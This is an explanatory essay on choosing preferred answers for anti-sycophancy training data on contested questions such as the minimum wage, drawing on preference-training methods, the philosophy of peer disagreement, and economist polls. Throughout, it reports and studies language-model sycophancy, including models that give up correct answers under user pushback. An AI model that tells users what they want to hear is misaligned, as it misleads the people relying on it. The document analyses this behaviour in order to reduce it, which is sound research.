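# Training AI models to disagree with users on questions where experts disagree

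## What the preferred answer should say when no answer is settled

Sycophancy in language models is the tendency to fit an answer to the user's views or wishes when evidence and good judgement do not warrant it. A sycophantic model may agree with a false statement because the user believes it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. Developers try to reduce this tendency with anti-sycophancy data, which are training examples meant to teach a model not to follow the user's stated opinion. Each example needs a preferred answer for the model to learn from. If the user has made a factual mistake, developers can base that answer on the facts. But people also ask about economics, ethics and public policy, where there is often no agreed answer, so developers have to decide what the preferred answer should say.

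The review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found no systematic definition of sycophancy across the studies it covered. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false stance in its formal analysis, although its introduction also mentions echoing an ideological position on a contestable claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so a model may agree freely with a user who is right. Both definitions require somebody to decide first whether the user is wrong. Sycophancy is "hard to measure when there is no right answer to violate", as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) puts it, and it is hard to train away for the same reason.

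### How a model learns from preferred answers

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It then learns from written examples of prompts with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it goes through preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each preference pair, an annotator marks one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. The annotator is a person or a model standing in for one.

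Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that the annotator chooses A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when they are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

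Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β log(π(A) / π₀(A)), where π(A) is the answer's probability under the model in training, π₀(A) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. (The full expression has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared.) Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a quantity that training can improve directly, by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

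Neither method checks whether the preferred answer is true. Both rely only on the annotator's mark, so if annotators reward agreement, the model learns to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that annotators sometimes do reward agreement. Preference pairs are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three openly documented model families and found that, after supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Anti-sycophancy data can therefore also be fine-tuning examples, which still require somebody to write a good answer but don't need a rejected one.

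### Two preference pairs

Suppose a user tells the model that 2 + 2 = 5 and asks whether it agrees. The preferred answer gives the sum as 4, and the rejected one agrees with the user. Any two competent annotators would mark this pair the same way, and a program could produce thousands like it. For *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built all their training examples from claims with known labels.

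Now suppose the user says that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. An answer that simply applauds the remark looks like a suitable rejected answer, though the user may turn out to be right. For the preferred answer there are several candidates:

- Employment does fall, but by less than the word "destroys" suggests.
- Most increases cost few jobs or none.
- Economists disagree, and these are the findings on each side.
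- A small loss of jobs is more likely than not, and a larger increase would make losses likelier.

All four resist the user to some degree, so any of them could serve as anti-sycophancy data. The top two contradict each other, or nearly do.

Recent evidence does not settle which is correct. In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years employment in limited-service restaurants was about 3.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, uses the same two government data sources and finds an effect near zero. In a conventional comparison with other places, he estimates that employment fell by 0.19% for each 1% rise in wages. When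 he reweights those places to match California's earlier path, the estimated fall is 0.04%. Since he estimates that the law raised wages by about 7%, these estimates imply job losses of about 1.3% and 0.3%. Across 32 versions of the analysis, his estimates range from a 0.29% fall in employment to a 0.26% increase for each 1% rise in wages. A Berkeley working paper, reported on by Fortune (2026), found no reduction in employment and an 11% rise in weekly pay.

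Clemens and colleagues discuss Dube's results in the current version of their paper, and Dube discusses their earlier results in his. Informed people therefore disagree about the effect of the minimum wage on employment even after considering the same evidence and arguments, which makes the question contested in the sense that matters here.

Someone who says that minimum wages destroy jobs usually also means that they are a bad idea, a value judgement that does not follow from the employment figures alone. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent academic economists, asked about the two claims separately in a poll on a federal minimum of $9. One question was whether the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment. The other was whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits to workers who do find jobs, to make the policy desirable.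 Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small negative effect on employment but a rise in the earnings of low-skilled workers overall. Robert Hall of Stanford noted that some fairly clean natural experiments had found no effect on jobs, but objected that the gains go to somewhat more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago said the answer to the policy question depends on your social welfare function, that is, on how you weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

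If the annotator nevertheless picks "most increases cost few jobs or none" as the preferred answer, training makes the model more likely both to disagree with the user and to take that position on wages. The model may learn to disagree with users, to treat minimum wages as harmless, or some mixture of the two. The unwanted part is called opinion leakage, which happens when the opinions of annotators, rule-writers or teacher models pass into a trained model through its data. The arithmetic pair also teaches a position, but nobody objects to a model learning that 2 + 2 = 4.

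Adding a prompt that takes the opposite view does not remove the difficulty. Another user might say that a higher minimum wage never costs a single job. If the preferred answer opposes this user too, by arguing that jobs do disappear, the model learns to contradict users whichever side they take. If the preferred answer instead keeps to the position the annotator chose before, the model learns that position, so it largely agrees with one user and opposes the other.

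Common tests of sycophancy have the same weakness. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses questions from a survey of philosophers, a survey of language-processing researchers and a political quiz, and counts a model as sycophantic whenever its choice matches the opinion in the user's profile. The political sample has 159 liberal profiles and 141 conservative ones, so a model that gave everyone the liberal answer would count as sycophantic 53% of the time, while a model that always disagreed with the user would get a perfect score. But a user's message may contain real evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, and a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. A restaurant owner who reports cutting two shifts after a wage increase has given the model a little information, which it should not ignore.

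### Four kinds of question

The preferred answer should depend on why people disagree. How a minimum wage affects employment is a contested empirical question. It has a true answer, at least for a given increase in a given place, and better data could reduce the disagreement among economists.

Whether it is wrong to eat meat is a contested moral question. Two people could agree on every fact about farms and animal minds and still answer differently. How to weigh higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others is also a contested moral question.

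Contested political questions are about what a government should do, and they usually involve both disputed facts and disputed values. One example is whether the United States should do more about climate change. In a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

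The public is similarly divided over the cause of the warming. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), which draws on the same survey, found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attribute it mostly to human activity. In *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues asked 153 independently confirmed climate experts, and 98.7% said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. The question is settled but politicised, because experts largely agree on the answer while the public divides along political lines. A government can also take a side in the political dispute without making the science any less settled. In 2025 the US National Academies called the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute", while the administration, as CBS News reported, was moving to revoke the official finding that those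 gases threaten public health.

Public opinion is a poor guide to which questions are settled. Only 48% of American adults in the Pew survey said that warming is mostly human-caused, so a representative panel of annotators voting by majority could fail to mark the correct answer as preferred. More educated annotators would not reliably do better, since about one in five Republicans gives the human-caused answer at every level of education.

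Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a language model as a grader to sort each user claim under one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. The response should correct an invalid claim, present a balance of perspectives on a contested one, and engage respectfully with a value-based one without validating or challenging it. The scheme allows for the kinds of question above, but much of the judgment that previously went into choosing the preferred answer now goes into choosing the label.

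### Who could supply the missing answer

The simplest approach is to let annotators choose the preferred answer. The result then depends on who the annotators are and what the developer asks of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared human choices in three datasets, focusing on contested claims about morals and relationships. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 19.6 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values from annotators in five countries, the margin was 3.3 points.

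A developer can limit annotators' freedom with written guidelines, in which case whoever writes the guidelines decides the answer, or at least its general form. Annotators must still use judgement, though. Three of the Meta researchers marked 299 responses for inappropriate agreement, then discussed the cases on which they differed. Even after the discussion, one found inappropriate agreement in 139 responses and another in 110.

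Many developers now have a teacher model write the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose makers published its training data. For 125,000 of its preference pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller one every rejected answer. The large model was also far more sycophantic than the small one. Training on these pairs produced a model that abandoned correct answers under pressure 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the figure was 0.6%. They found no open examples of this behaviour in the data, so reading the pairs one by one may not reveal what a model will learn from them. The experiment measured how models respond to pushback on factual questions, and it does not show that a teacher's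 views on wages would pass to its student in the same way.

The preferred answer can also come from the model itself. A developer can ask the question without the user's opinion, record the reply, and train the model to give the same reply when the opinion is included. This method, called consistency training, needs no outside authority, but the reply it preserves may still be an opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) put opposite stances to a model and measured how often it agreed with each. The model agreed with nearly everyone on tea versus coffee. On vegetarianism, it agreed with one stance in 85% of trials and never with the other, which shows a firm view on a contested moral question rather than sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's judgement differently. For personal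 conflicts, where no correct answer exists, a frozen copy of the model plays the people the advice would affect, and the preferred answer is one that none of them vetoes. For a question about wages, these people might include a cook, a franchise owner and somebody looking for work, but the model would still choose them and imagine their objections.

The developer could instead survey experts. This is more appealing for the employment question than for the trade-off, since economists have no special authority over what is fair. The wording of the survey also matters. The panel's $9 question asked about a "noticeable" difficulty in finding work, and David Cutler of Harvard said the word made him pause. The Kent Clark Center asked another question about a $15 minimum and employment "in many states". The user who says that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs has not specified an amount or a place,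 so it is unclear which survey result would apply.

### Answers that take no side

The preferred answer can set out the range of views instead of picking one. When a single answer is meant to include every reasonable view, this aim is called Overton pluralism. For the running example, such an answer would report the 3.5% loss and the near-zero estimates, explain why the researchers differ, and note that people who accept the same estimate can still disagree about the policy. Both of the users above could get the same answer, which removes the pressure toward a contrarian model. Someone must still decide which views are reasonable. If that person is too generous, the result is false balance, which means presenting views as comparably supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a user who asks by what mechanism vaccines cause autism.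 A reply that mentions various theories and a continuing debate sounds careful, but they class it as clearly sycophantic because it hides a scientific consensus the user would rather not hear.

The other main alternative is to state calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be correct, and likewise for other confidence levels. A preferred answer might say that a moderate increase will probably have a small effect on employment, and give the chance of a loss above some threshold. It can lean toward one side as far as the evidence does, so the same method allows it to say "almost certainly" about human-caused warming. This approach works best for the empirical part of the user's claim, because no later employment figure can show whether 60% was the right confidence to have in the fairness of a trade-off.

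## Philosophical arguments about what to believe when experts disagree

Economists who have read the same studies of a wage law can reach opposite conclusions about it, and anyone who listens to both sides has to decide how confident to be. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well placed to answer it, usually because they have the same evidence and similar ability to judge it. Most of the debate is about what peers should believe when they learn that they disagree. A language model is usually not a party to the dispute and has read both sides. The arguments still matter for its training, because the answers it is trained to give on contested questions should express a degree of confidence that someone could reasonably hold.

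### Splitting the difference

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total equally. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times before, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be correct.

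Christensen extends the lesson to questions that need judgement. Two forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% while the other puts it at 45%. Christensen thinks each should move toward the other's estimate. He also considers two doctors who weigh the same evidence differently, and one is 65% confident in a diagnosis while the other is 35% confident. If the first doctor admits that his colleague's figure is just as well supported as his own, he can hardly prescribe an excruciating treatment on the basis of his own figure.

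Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, a general rule that you should give the judgment of someone you consider as reliable as yourself the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking that she is as good a judge as you are. Nobody tells you which horses won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you had the better record, without ever having checked your verdicts against the results. Elga calls this absurd and infers that you should have been 50% confident in each case.

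How the rule applies depends on how likely you thought you were to be right in a disagreement of this kind, before you worked through the question. If your friend thinks badly in hot weather and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. You may also favour it if you calculate that each share of a modest bill is $28 and your friend says $280, because you can expect in advance that when an answer strikes you as insane, the other person has probably made the mistake.

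Suppose two economists with equally good records have read the same studies of California's wage law. One thinks it 80% likely that the law caused job losses, and the other thinks it 20% likely. On the simplest version of the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. A model that regarded them as peers would tell the user that the law was about as likely as not to have caused job losses.

### Who counts as a peer

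The equal weight view seems to leave nobody with any convictions about politics or ethics, because thoughtful people disagree about almost every interesting question in those fields. Elga calls this objection the problem of spinelessness, and he answers that people have fewer peers than they think.

Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls, when it is permissible to withhold treatment from dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these other questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be the one who is wrong if they disagree about it. Beth is therefore not Ann's peer on abortion in Elga's sense, however clever and well informed she is. Multiplication is different because Ann can judge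 Beth's arithmetic without relying on any disputed view.

A critic might reply that Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as one large disagreement. Elga responds that once Ann sets aside so much of her outlook, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be, so the equal weight view gives no definite verdict.

This reply may save individuals from spinelessness, but it makes the view much less useful to a developer. Two annotators like Ann and Beth could both follow Elga's rule correctly, give most weight to people who share their outlook, and mark opposite answers as preferred. Their own opinions would then enter the data through their choice of experts. The employment question probably falls between the multiplication and abortion cases. Economists can compare their records on similar questions, but their views about wage laws are also tied to broader views about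 how labour markets work.

### Letting the evidence count

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence that the two sides originally disagreed about. In one of his cases, two people share evidence that makes a hypothesis unlikely. One judges the evidence correctly and has a credence of 0.2, while the other misjudges it and has a credence of 0.8. The equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5, whatever the evidence was. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who reasoned well should have to move as far as the person who reasoned badly.

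The equal weight view also has a problem when peers come to agree. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They then compare answers and both adopt the average, 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, although neither has offered the other a good reason for it.

An opposing position, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, is that whoever has judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion despite the disagreement. Philosophers call views that allow this "steadfast". Kelly once leaned toward the right-reasons view but came to think it too strong. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently declares it unsound. She is right, but she would be unreasonable to stay practically certain, because she knows that she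 can make mistakes and their verdicts are evidence that she has made one. Kelly calls such evidence higher-order because it concerns how well someone has handled the original evidence.

On his own total evidence view, both kinds of evidence count, and their relative weight varies from case to case. A valid proof can justify staying largely confident despite one colleague's doubts. When very many peers reach their views independently, their opinions can outweigh almost any argument.

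Other philosophers reject the dispute's assumption that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. Kelly also doubts it. If 0.7 and a slightly lower figure are both reasonable, he sees no reason why two people who hold them should change their minds when they meet. A model trained on this view could give a range and say that reasonable people might settle anywhere within it. This tolerance has limits when someone must choose, as in Christensen's example of the doctors, where a patient needs one treatment or the other.

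The views lead to different answers for the two economists. Suppose the studies, correctly read, support a 20% chance that the law cost jobs.

| View | Chance of job losses a model would state | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 50% | A choice of peers |
| Total evidence | Between 20% and 50% | A choice of peers and a judgement of the studies |
| Right reasons | 20% | A judgement of the studies |
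| Extra weight for one's own judgement | Closer to the model's first reading, right or wrong | A reason to trust that reading |

Kelly's view seems the most plausible of these accounts of reasonable belief, because it would be odd to ignore either the studies or the people who know them best. It is also the hardest to turn into training data, because an annotator has to judge what the studies support, and the annotator's own opinion about wages may bias that judgment.

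### Whether the equal weight view undermines itself

According to conciliatory views, people should move their beliefs toward those of peers who disagree with them. Philosophers disagree about whether such views are correct, which creates a problem for anyone who holds one. Christensen (2013) works through the problem in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* with two characters. Connie is 99% confident in a conciliatory view. Steadman, whom she regards as her equal in philosophy, is just as confident in a steadfast view, which allows people to keep their beliefs despite such disagreement. Connie follows her own view and lowers her confidence in it to about 50%.

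Connie now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stood firm at 99%. If she averages that figure with the 50% that conciliation recommends, she gets about 75%. But that makes her more confident that conciliation is right, so she should give its recommendation more weight, which brings her to about 62%. If she keeps repeating this step, her confidence settles close to two thirds. Christensen still finds the reasoning peculiar, because the more confident Connie is in conciliation, the more her method pushes her to doubt it.

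A more serious objection is that a rule gives inconsistent advice if it sometimes requires people to abandon it for a rival rule, since the two rules can recommend different beliefs in the same situation. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts this objection and proposes being conciliatory about many matters but not about disagreement itself. He argues that this exception is not arbitrary, though it can look like special pleading, because any coherent method has to favour itself in this way. He compares it to a consumer magazine that ranks itself first among consumer magazines. The magazine can't consistently recommend one toaster and also tell readers to trust a rival that recommends another.

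Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, again argues that conciliationism is self-defeating. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, replies that much of the trouble comes from higher-order evidence in general. He argues that if evidence of one's own fallibility should affect one's beliefs at all, the conciliatory view probably follows.

The objection is less damaging for a developer than it sounds. A developer can consistently train a model to split the difference between economists who disagree, without splitting the difference over whether that policy is right. But the developer then has to defend the policy separately, and users may ask the model which theory of disagreement is correct, which is itself a contested question.

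### A layperson facing two experts

So far the people who disagree have all been able to assess the evidence. Most annotators can't assess a dispute between labour economists, and neither can most users. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
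- how many other experts agree with each of them
- credentials and assessments by people qualified to judge them
- interests and biases
- past track records

A novice may not be able to tell whether an argument is sound but may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as weak evidence, since a polished debater can give the same impression. Comparing replies does not help much with the California studies, because Clemens and colleagues discuss Dube's results and Dube discusses theirs. Experts' interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

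Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which expert to trust. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe a century ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Economists' forecasts of next year's unemployment rate can be checked in a similar way. Their estimates of how a wage law affected employment are harder to check, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without the law.

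That leaves the numbers, and an annotator might reasonably be tempted to go with the majority. How much a majority is worth depends on whether its members reached their views independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone speaks, and three experts are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. An expert who endorses the claim is four times as likely to do so if it is true (0.8 / 0.2 = 4), so the endorsement multiplies the odds by 4. An expert who rejects it divides them by 4. If two endorse it, one rejects it, and their errors are independent, the odds are

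1 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 to 1

The majority view is therefore 80% likely to be right. Now suppose the two who agree simply took their opinion from the same source, which is also right 80% of the time. Their agreement counts once, and the odds become

1 × 4 × ¼ = 1 to 1

The probability falls to 50%, although the vote count would be the same. With independent experts of this kind, only the size of the majority's lead matters, not the size of the panel, so a split of 51 to 49 would make the majority view about 94% likely to be true. This is one reason not to treat the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that it is true.

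Goldman's proof covers more than outright copying. A second expert adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If she would follow him 40% of the time in either case, her agreement adds no evidence. But an expert who hears a colleague's argument, looks for flaws in it and is then persuaded does add some, because she might have caught a mistake. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that the principle behind the proof is not true in general and that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose her teacher because of his record also seems to give outsiders some evidence about that record, though this would rarely make her agreement worth as much as an independent expert's.

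Kelly uses the same point to argue that people need not give up their views whenever opinion is divided. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Since many of them seem to have taken the view from their teachers, the number of people on each side would be weak evidence of which side is right.

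The arithmetic applies to preference data. A thousand labels from one teacher model may amount to a single opinion about the minimum wage. A user who simply asserts that minimum wage laws destroy jobs also adds very little, because the model's training data already includes millions of people repeating that claim. If the user is a labour economist who has studied the question independently, her opinion should count for more.

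### Whether anyone is an expert on morality

Goldman's tests are much harder to apply to the question of whether eating meat is wrong. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have some advantages in training in argument, familiarity with moral concepts, and time to think. These are reasons to expect philosophers to reason better on average, but they do not show which of two trained philosophers to believe, and philosophers also disagree about eating meat.

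Sarah McGrath, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), points out that people have no independent way to check whether someone is reliable about morality. They can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see if it rains. To check a moral expert, they have to compare her verdicts with moral views they already hold, so they would end up certifying experts who agree with them.

Even if people could identify a moral expert, deferring to her might be improper. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), McGrath considers someone who knows the relevant facts and accepts a moral conclusion purely on another person's word. This seems odd, while accepting a chemist's word about a compound does not. Alison Hills offers an explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong and believes the friend's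 answer that it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but says she does not understand why it is wrong. She could not explain it to anyone else or work out what follows for eggs or leather.

Other philosophers are less worried about deferring to others on moral questions. Paulina Sliwa (*In Defense of Moral Testimony*, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with asking friends for moral advice, as people often do, sometimes because they suspect that self-interest is distorting their own judgement. David Enoch (*A Defense of Moral Deference*, 2014) argues that if following someone else's judgement makes you less likely to wrong a third person, refusing to follow it exposes that person to a risk you could have avoided.

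Suppose Eleanor asks a language model instead of her friend. If Hills is right, the most useful answer would give her the considerations and help her think them through, and a verdict alone would do little for her. Enoch's argument would support giving a verdict if the model were more likely than Eleanor to be right, but McGrath argues that nobody has a neutral way to establish this. Giving reasons is safer, especially since one model may answer millions of people. If they all adopted its verdict, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the model's single opinion.

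A model can still rely on experts for the factual parts of a moral question. For example, whether fish feel pain is a question for biologists, and the model may need to correct a user who gets it wrong before they can discuss the moral argument.

### Which issues to teach as controversial

Teachers have faced a version of the annotator's problem for decades. When a teacher treats an issue as controversial, she sets out several views without steering pupils toward any of them. Philosophers of education disagree about which issues teachers should treat this way.

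An issue is controversial under the behavioural criterion if substantial numbers of people disagree about it. Robert Dearden rejected this criterion in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981) in favour of an epistemic one, under which an issue is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. Michael Hand defends the epistemic criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). He argues that education should help pupils to hold beliefs for good reasons, and that a teacher who presents a settled matter as open misleads them about how strong the reasons are. He also opposes the political criterion, under which teachers should treat a moral question as controversial unless the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal basic rights, entail an answer.

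The behavioural and epistemic criteria have different implications for how to teach settled but politicised questions, such as the cause of global warming. A teacher who applied the behavioural criterion would present both sides because the public disagrees, but under Hand's epistemic criterion she would teach the answer that the evidence supports.

All three criteria apply to the question of whether gay relationships are morally wrong. Many people disagree about this, so it is controversial on the behavioural criterion. It may also be controversial on the political criterion. Public values require equal rights for gay people, but a citizen can accept those rights and still think the relationships are wrong. Hand has argued that the arguments against such relationships fail, and that schools should therefore teach that there is nothing wrong with them.

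The example also shows why some people distrust the epistemic criterion. Somebody must decide which arguments fail, and religious parents may not accept the decision. The political criterion is attractive because citizens who disagree about much else might agree to it. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), give weight to whether an issue is actively debated in public, for example in legislatures, courts and election campaigns, because pupils need practice discussing the questions they will vote on. In *The Controversy over Controversies* (2014), Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith argue for flexibility, and for teaching in which the teacher defends a view but leaves pupils room to reject it.

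For empirical questions, Hand's epistemic criterion seems clearly better than counting how many members of the public disagree, since vaccines do not become less safe when more people doubt them. The definition of a contested question uses a behavioural test, but it counts only disagreement among people who know the subject. This test works as a practical substitute for Hand's criterion when those people's opinions are reasonably independent. It works less well for moral questions, where there is no neutral way to say who the informed people are.

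### Why a model should not simply contradict the user

All of these approaches can produce an answer without taking the user's view into account, but a model trained always to disagree has to base its answer on that view.

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose half of users favour each. Let U be the user's view and A the model's answer. Their mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other:

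I(U; A) = Σ P(u, a) log₂ [ P(u, a) / (P(u) P(a)) ]

A sycophant always answers with the user's view, U, so only two combinations of view and answer occur, each with probability ½. Since P(u) and P(a) are also ½, each combination contributes ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = ½, and the mutual information is one bit. A contrarian model always gives the opposite of U, and the same calculation again gives one bit. Anyone who knows the user's view can predict either model's answer perfectly. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a mutual information of zero.

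How often a model disagrees with users doesn't reliably show whether it is following their views. If 70% of users hold a view that happens to be right, a model that reaches the right view independently will still agree with 70% of them.

| Model | Users it contradicts | Information about the user's view | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophant | 0% | 0.88 bits | 70% |
| Contrarian | 100% | 0.88 bits | 30% |
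| Always gives the majority view | 30% | 0 | 100% |
| Always gives the minority view | 70% | 0 | 0% |

The model that always gives the majority view contradicts only 30% of users, even though users' opinions have no effect on its answers. A developer who rewarded disagreement would prefer the model that is always wrong. The contrarian also does worse than the sycophant here, because most users are right and it opposes them.

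A model that answered by tossing a coin would also score zero, so independence from the user is not enough to make an answer good. Evidence in the user's message still counts, and Elga's account of deference suggests how to use it. In one of his cases, a forecaster thinks rain is unlikely because she doesn't know that someone is secretly seeding the clouds. A person who knows about the seeding should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about it too. Similarly, when the restaurant owner says she cut two shifts, the model should give her the answer that the evidence, including her report, supports. It should give the same answer to an owner who reports the same facts but holds the opposite opinion of the law.

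## Surveys of how far experts disagree

A developer who doesn't want to choose the preferred answer on the minimum wage could use the answer most economists give. This only works if somebody has asked economists a suitable question and enough of them agree.

### The economists' panel

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets, has polled a panel of prominent economists at American universities since September 2011. It has since added a European panel, and the two now have more than 80 members in total, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, describe how the American panel worked at first. It drew equally on the top seven economics departments and included men and women of different ages and political leanings. Panellists usually saw a draft of each statement and could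 object to the wording. They then answered on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

The center publishes the results as simple percentages and again with each answer weighted by confidence:

weighted share who agree = (sum of the confidence ratings of those who agree) / (sum of the ratings of everyone who answered)

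If three economists agree with a confidence of 4 and two disagree with a confidence of 9, weighting their answers by confidence lowers the share who agree from 60% to 40%.

In the poll on a $9 federal minimum wage, 34% of the panel agreed that the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. The panel had 38 members, so 13 economists agreed and 12 disagreed. A developer who used the more common view as the preferred answer would have relied on a margin of one person. Weighting by confidence raises the figures to 40% and 38%, mostly because the weighted figures leave out the four members who gave no opinion. Eighteen members agreed that the policy was desirable and 4 disagreed, so an annotator who argued against the policy because of the first result would have badly misjudged the panel's view of it.

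Confidence is also a doubtful measure of knowledge. Gordon and Dahl found that experts on a topic rated their confidence about 0.7 points higher than other panellists did. Economists with a doctorate from Chicago rated theirs 1.5 points higher than those with a doctorate from Berkeley, after allowing for expertise and several other characteristics. Weighting answers by confidence therefore gives a larger advantage to graduates of certain schools than to experts on the topic.

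The panel also voted on a $15 minimum wage. National Review (2021) gives the 2015 results, and FEE's *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021) gives the 2021 results.

| Year | Statement, in brief | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment | 34% | 24% | 32% |
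| 2015 | $15 by 2020 would make low-wage employment substantially lower | 26% | 38% | 24% |
| 2021 | $15 would lower low-wage employment in many states | 45% | 33% | 14% |

The rise in agreement from 26% to 45% between the two polls on a $15 minimum wage doesn't show that economists became more pessimistic, because the 2021 statement left out the word "substantially". Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented in 2015: "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." In 2021 his colleague Abhijit Banerjee asked whether he should answer yes if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%. Since September 2022 the Clark Center has used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to make a difference that matters, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear but experts might differ over whether the effect is substantial.

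People can easily drop qualifiers like these when they turn a poll into a label. National Review reported the 2015 result as the share of economists who thought a $15 minimum wage would lower employment, omitting the word "substantially". FEE, which opposes minimum wage laws, excluded unsure respondents from the 2021 poll and concluded that 76% of economists with a definite answer expected job losses. The arithmetic is right, but a model trained on that figure would learn that economists are much more certain than they are.

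### How often the economists agree

The minimum wage is probably an unusually hard case. Gordon and Dahl examined the panel's answers to its first 80 statements and found that only 6% went against the consensus. On 32 of the statements, nobody took the opposite side from the majority.

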